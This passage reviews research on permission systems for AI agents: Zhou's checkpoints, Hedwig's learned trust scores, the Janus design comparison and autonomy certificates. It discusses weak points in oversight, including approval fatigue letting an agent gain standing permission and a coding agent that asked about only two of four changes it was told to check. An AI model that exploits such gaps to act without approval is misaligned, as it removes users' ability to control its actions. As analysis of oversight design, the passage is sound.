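Of 48 people who tried Zhou and colleagues' checkpoints, 39 (81%) preferred them to checking only at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The comparison didn't include approving every action or having a second model review actions, so it doesn't show that checkpoints are better than Manual or auto mode. The method also minimises time rather than harm, so a checkpoint could come after step 15, too late to stop the agent from sending the wrong email at step 12.

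An agent could also learn how much supervision each user wants. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built a coding agent that does this. It scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, its effect on security and how often the developer has rejected similar actions. Actions with high scores run silently, those in the middle run but appear in a summary afterwards, and those with low scores require approval. The developer's decisions gradually change how much weight each feature gets. Learning does not alter strict rules, such as never editing a certain folder, and the developer can withdraw trust in one area without resetting the rest.

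Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with invented histories of a cautious developer and a permissive one. Another model judged that 4 of 11 proposed changes needed the cautious developer's approval. Hedwig asked about all four, and about two others that didn't need approval. Claude Code had written instructions to ask before such changes but asked about only two of the four, though the test left out its ordinary permission prompts. The permissive developer needed no questions, but Hedwig asked four, while Claude Code asked none. Each result comes from a single run on two small tasks, and no real users took part.

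The bigger problem is that such a system could infer too much from real users' approvals. Hedwig infers that developers want fewer interruptions once they have approved at least 90% of its proposals. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so the average user would pass a similar test whether or not they read the prompts. If those approvals came from fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues warn they may, the agent would gain standing permission from users who weren't paying attention. Considering whether a change is reversible would limit the damage, but Hedwig doesn't yet do this.

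Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, take a related approach to personal data. They studied people's decisions to find which circumstances matter, then trained a model to predict a user's next decision. Fatigue should distort the model less if it learns from choices users made carefully in a study, but people may want something different in situations the study didn't cover.

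Choosing among these designs requires testing them on the same tasks. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for this in *Janus* and compared six designs in three scenarios. They found that input from users could greatly improve privacy and security, that help from a model could reduce the mental effort involved, and that no design was best everywhere. Sometimes only the user has the necessary information. For example, if someone the agent doesn't recognize emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, the agent may be unable to tell whether the sender is a relative.

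One of the six designs turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the Janus tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one, the same weakness that affects "don't ask again". Simulated users answered the prompts in these tests, and they may not behave as real people do, so the results could change in a study with real users. Brigham and colleagues conclude that designers of permission systems must account for how people behave, including their fatigue.

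### Who should make the decision

No developer, user or administrator has enough information to set every permission well. A developer knows how often its reviewing model fails across millions of actions. The user knows what they meant by a request and which files they can't replace, and an administrator knows what the organisation has promised its customers.

Michael and Roesner give an example of how a developer's rule for everyone can go wrong. A product might block agents from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate someone who books through a specialist travel service and be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport number. Michael and Roesner conclude that users need to be able to set such policies themselves. Their argument is convincing where only the user is at risk, but less so for an agent with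 access to other people's records.

Organisations that run agents built by others can also set the default. On Thareja and colleagues' platform, scientists use agents from several companies, including Claude Code and Codex, under the same approval policy. The platform records whether an agent's suggested fix worked and how users rate its replies. Its operators plan to use these records to learn which types of action succeed without human correction, though they had no feedback to analyse when they described the system. An operator with such records could loosen permissions for one type of action at a time. The operator would also have less reason than the agent's developer to want people to use the agent more.

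Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, issued by an independent body. The body would assess an agent and certify how much autonomy it has, so that customers and other developers know how it behaves before they rely on it. A certificate wouldn't show whether that level of autonomy was a good default for a particular group of users. It would need to cover the reviewing model's rules, because Anthropic changed which pushes auto mode allows without renaming the mode.
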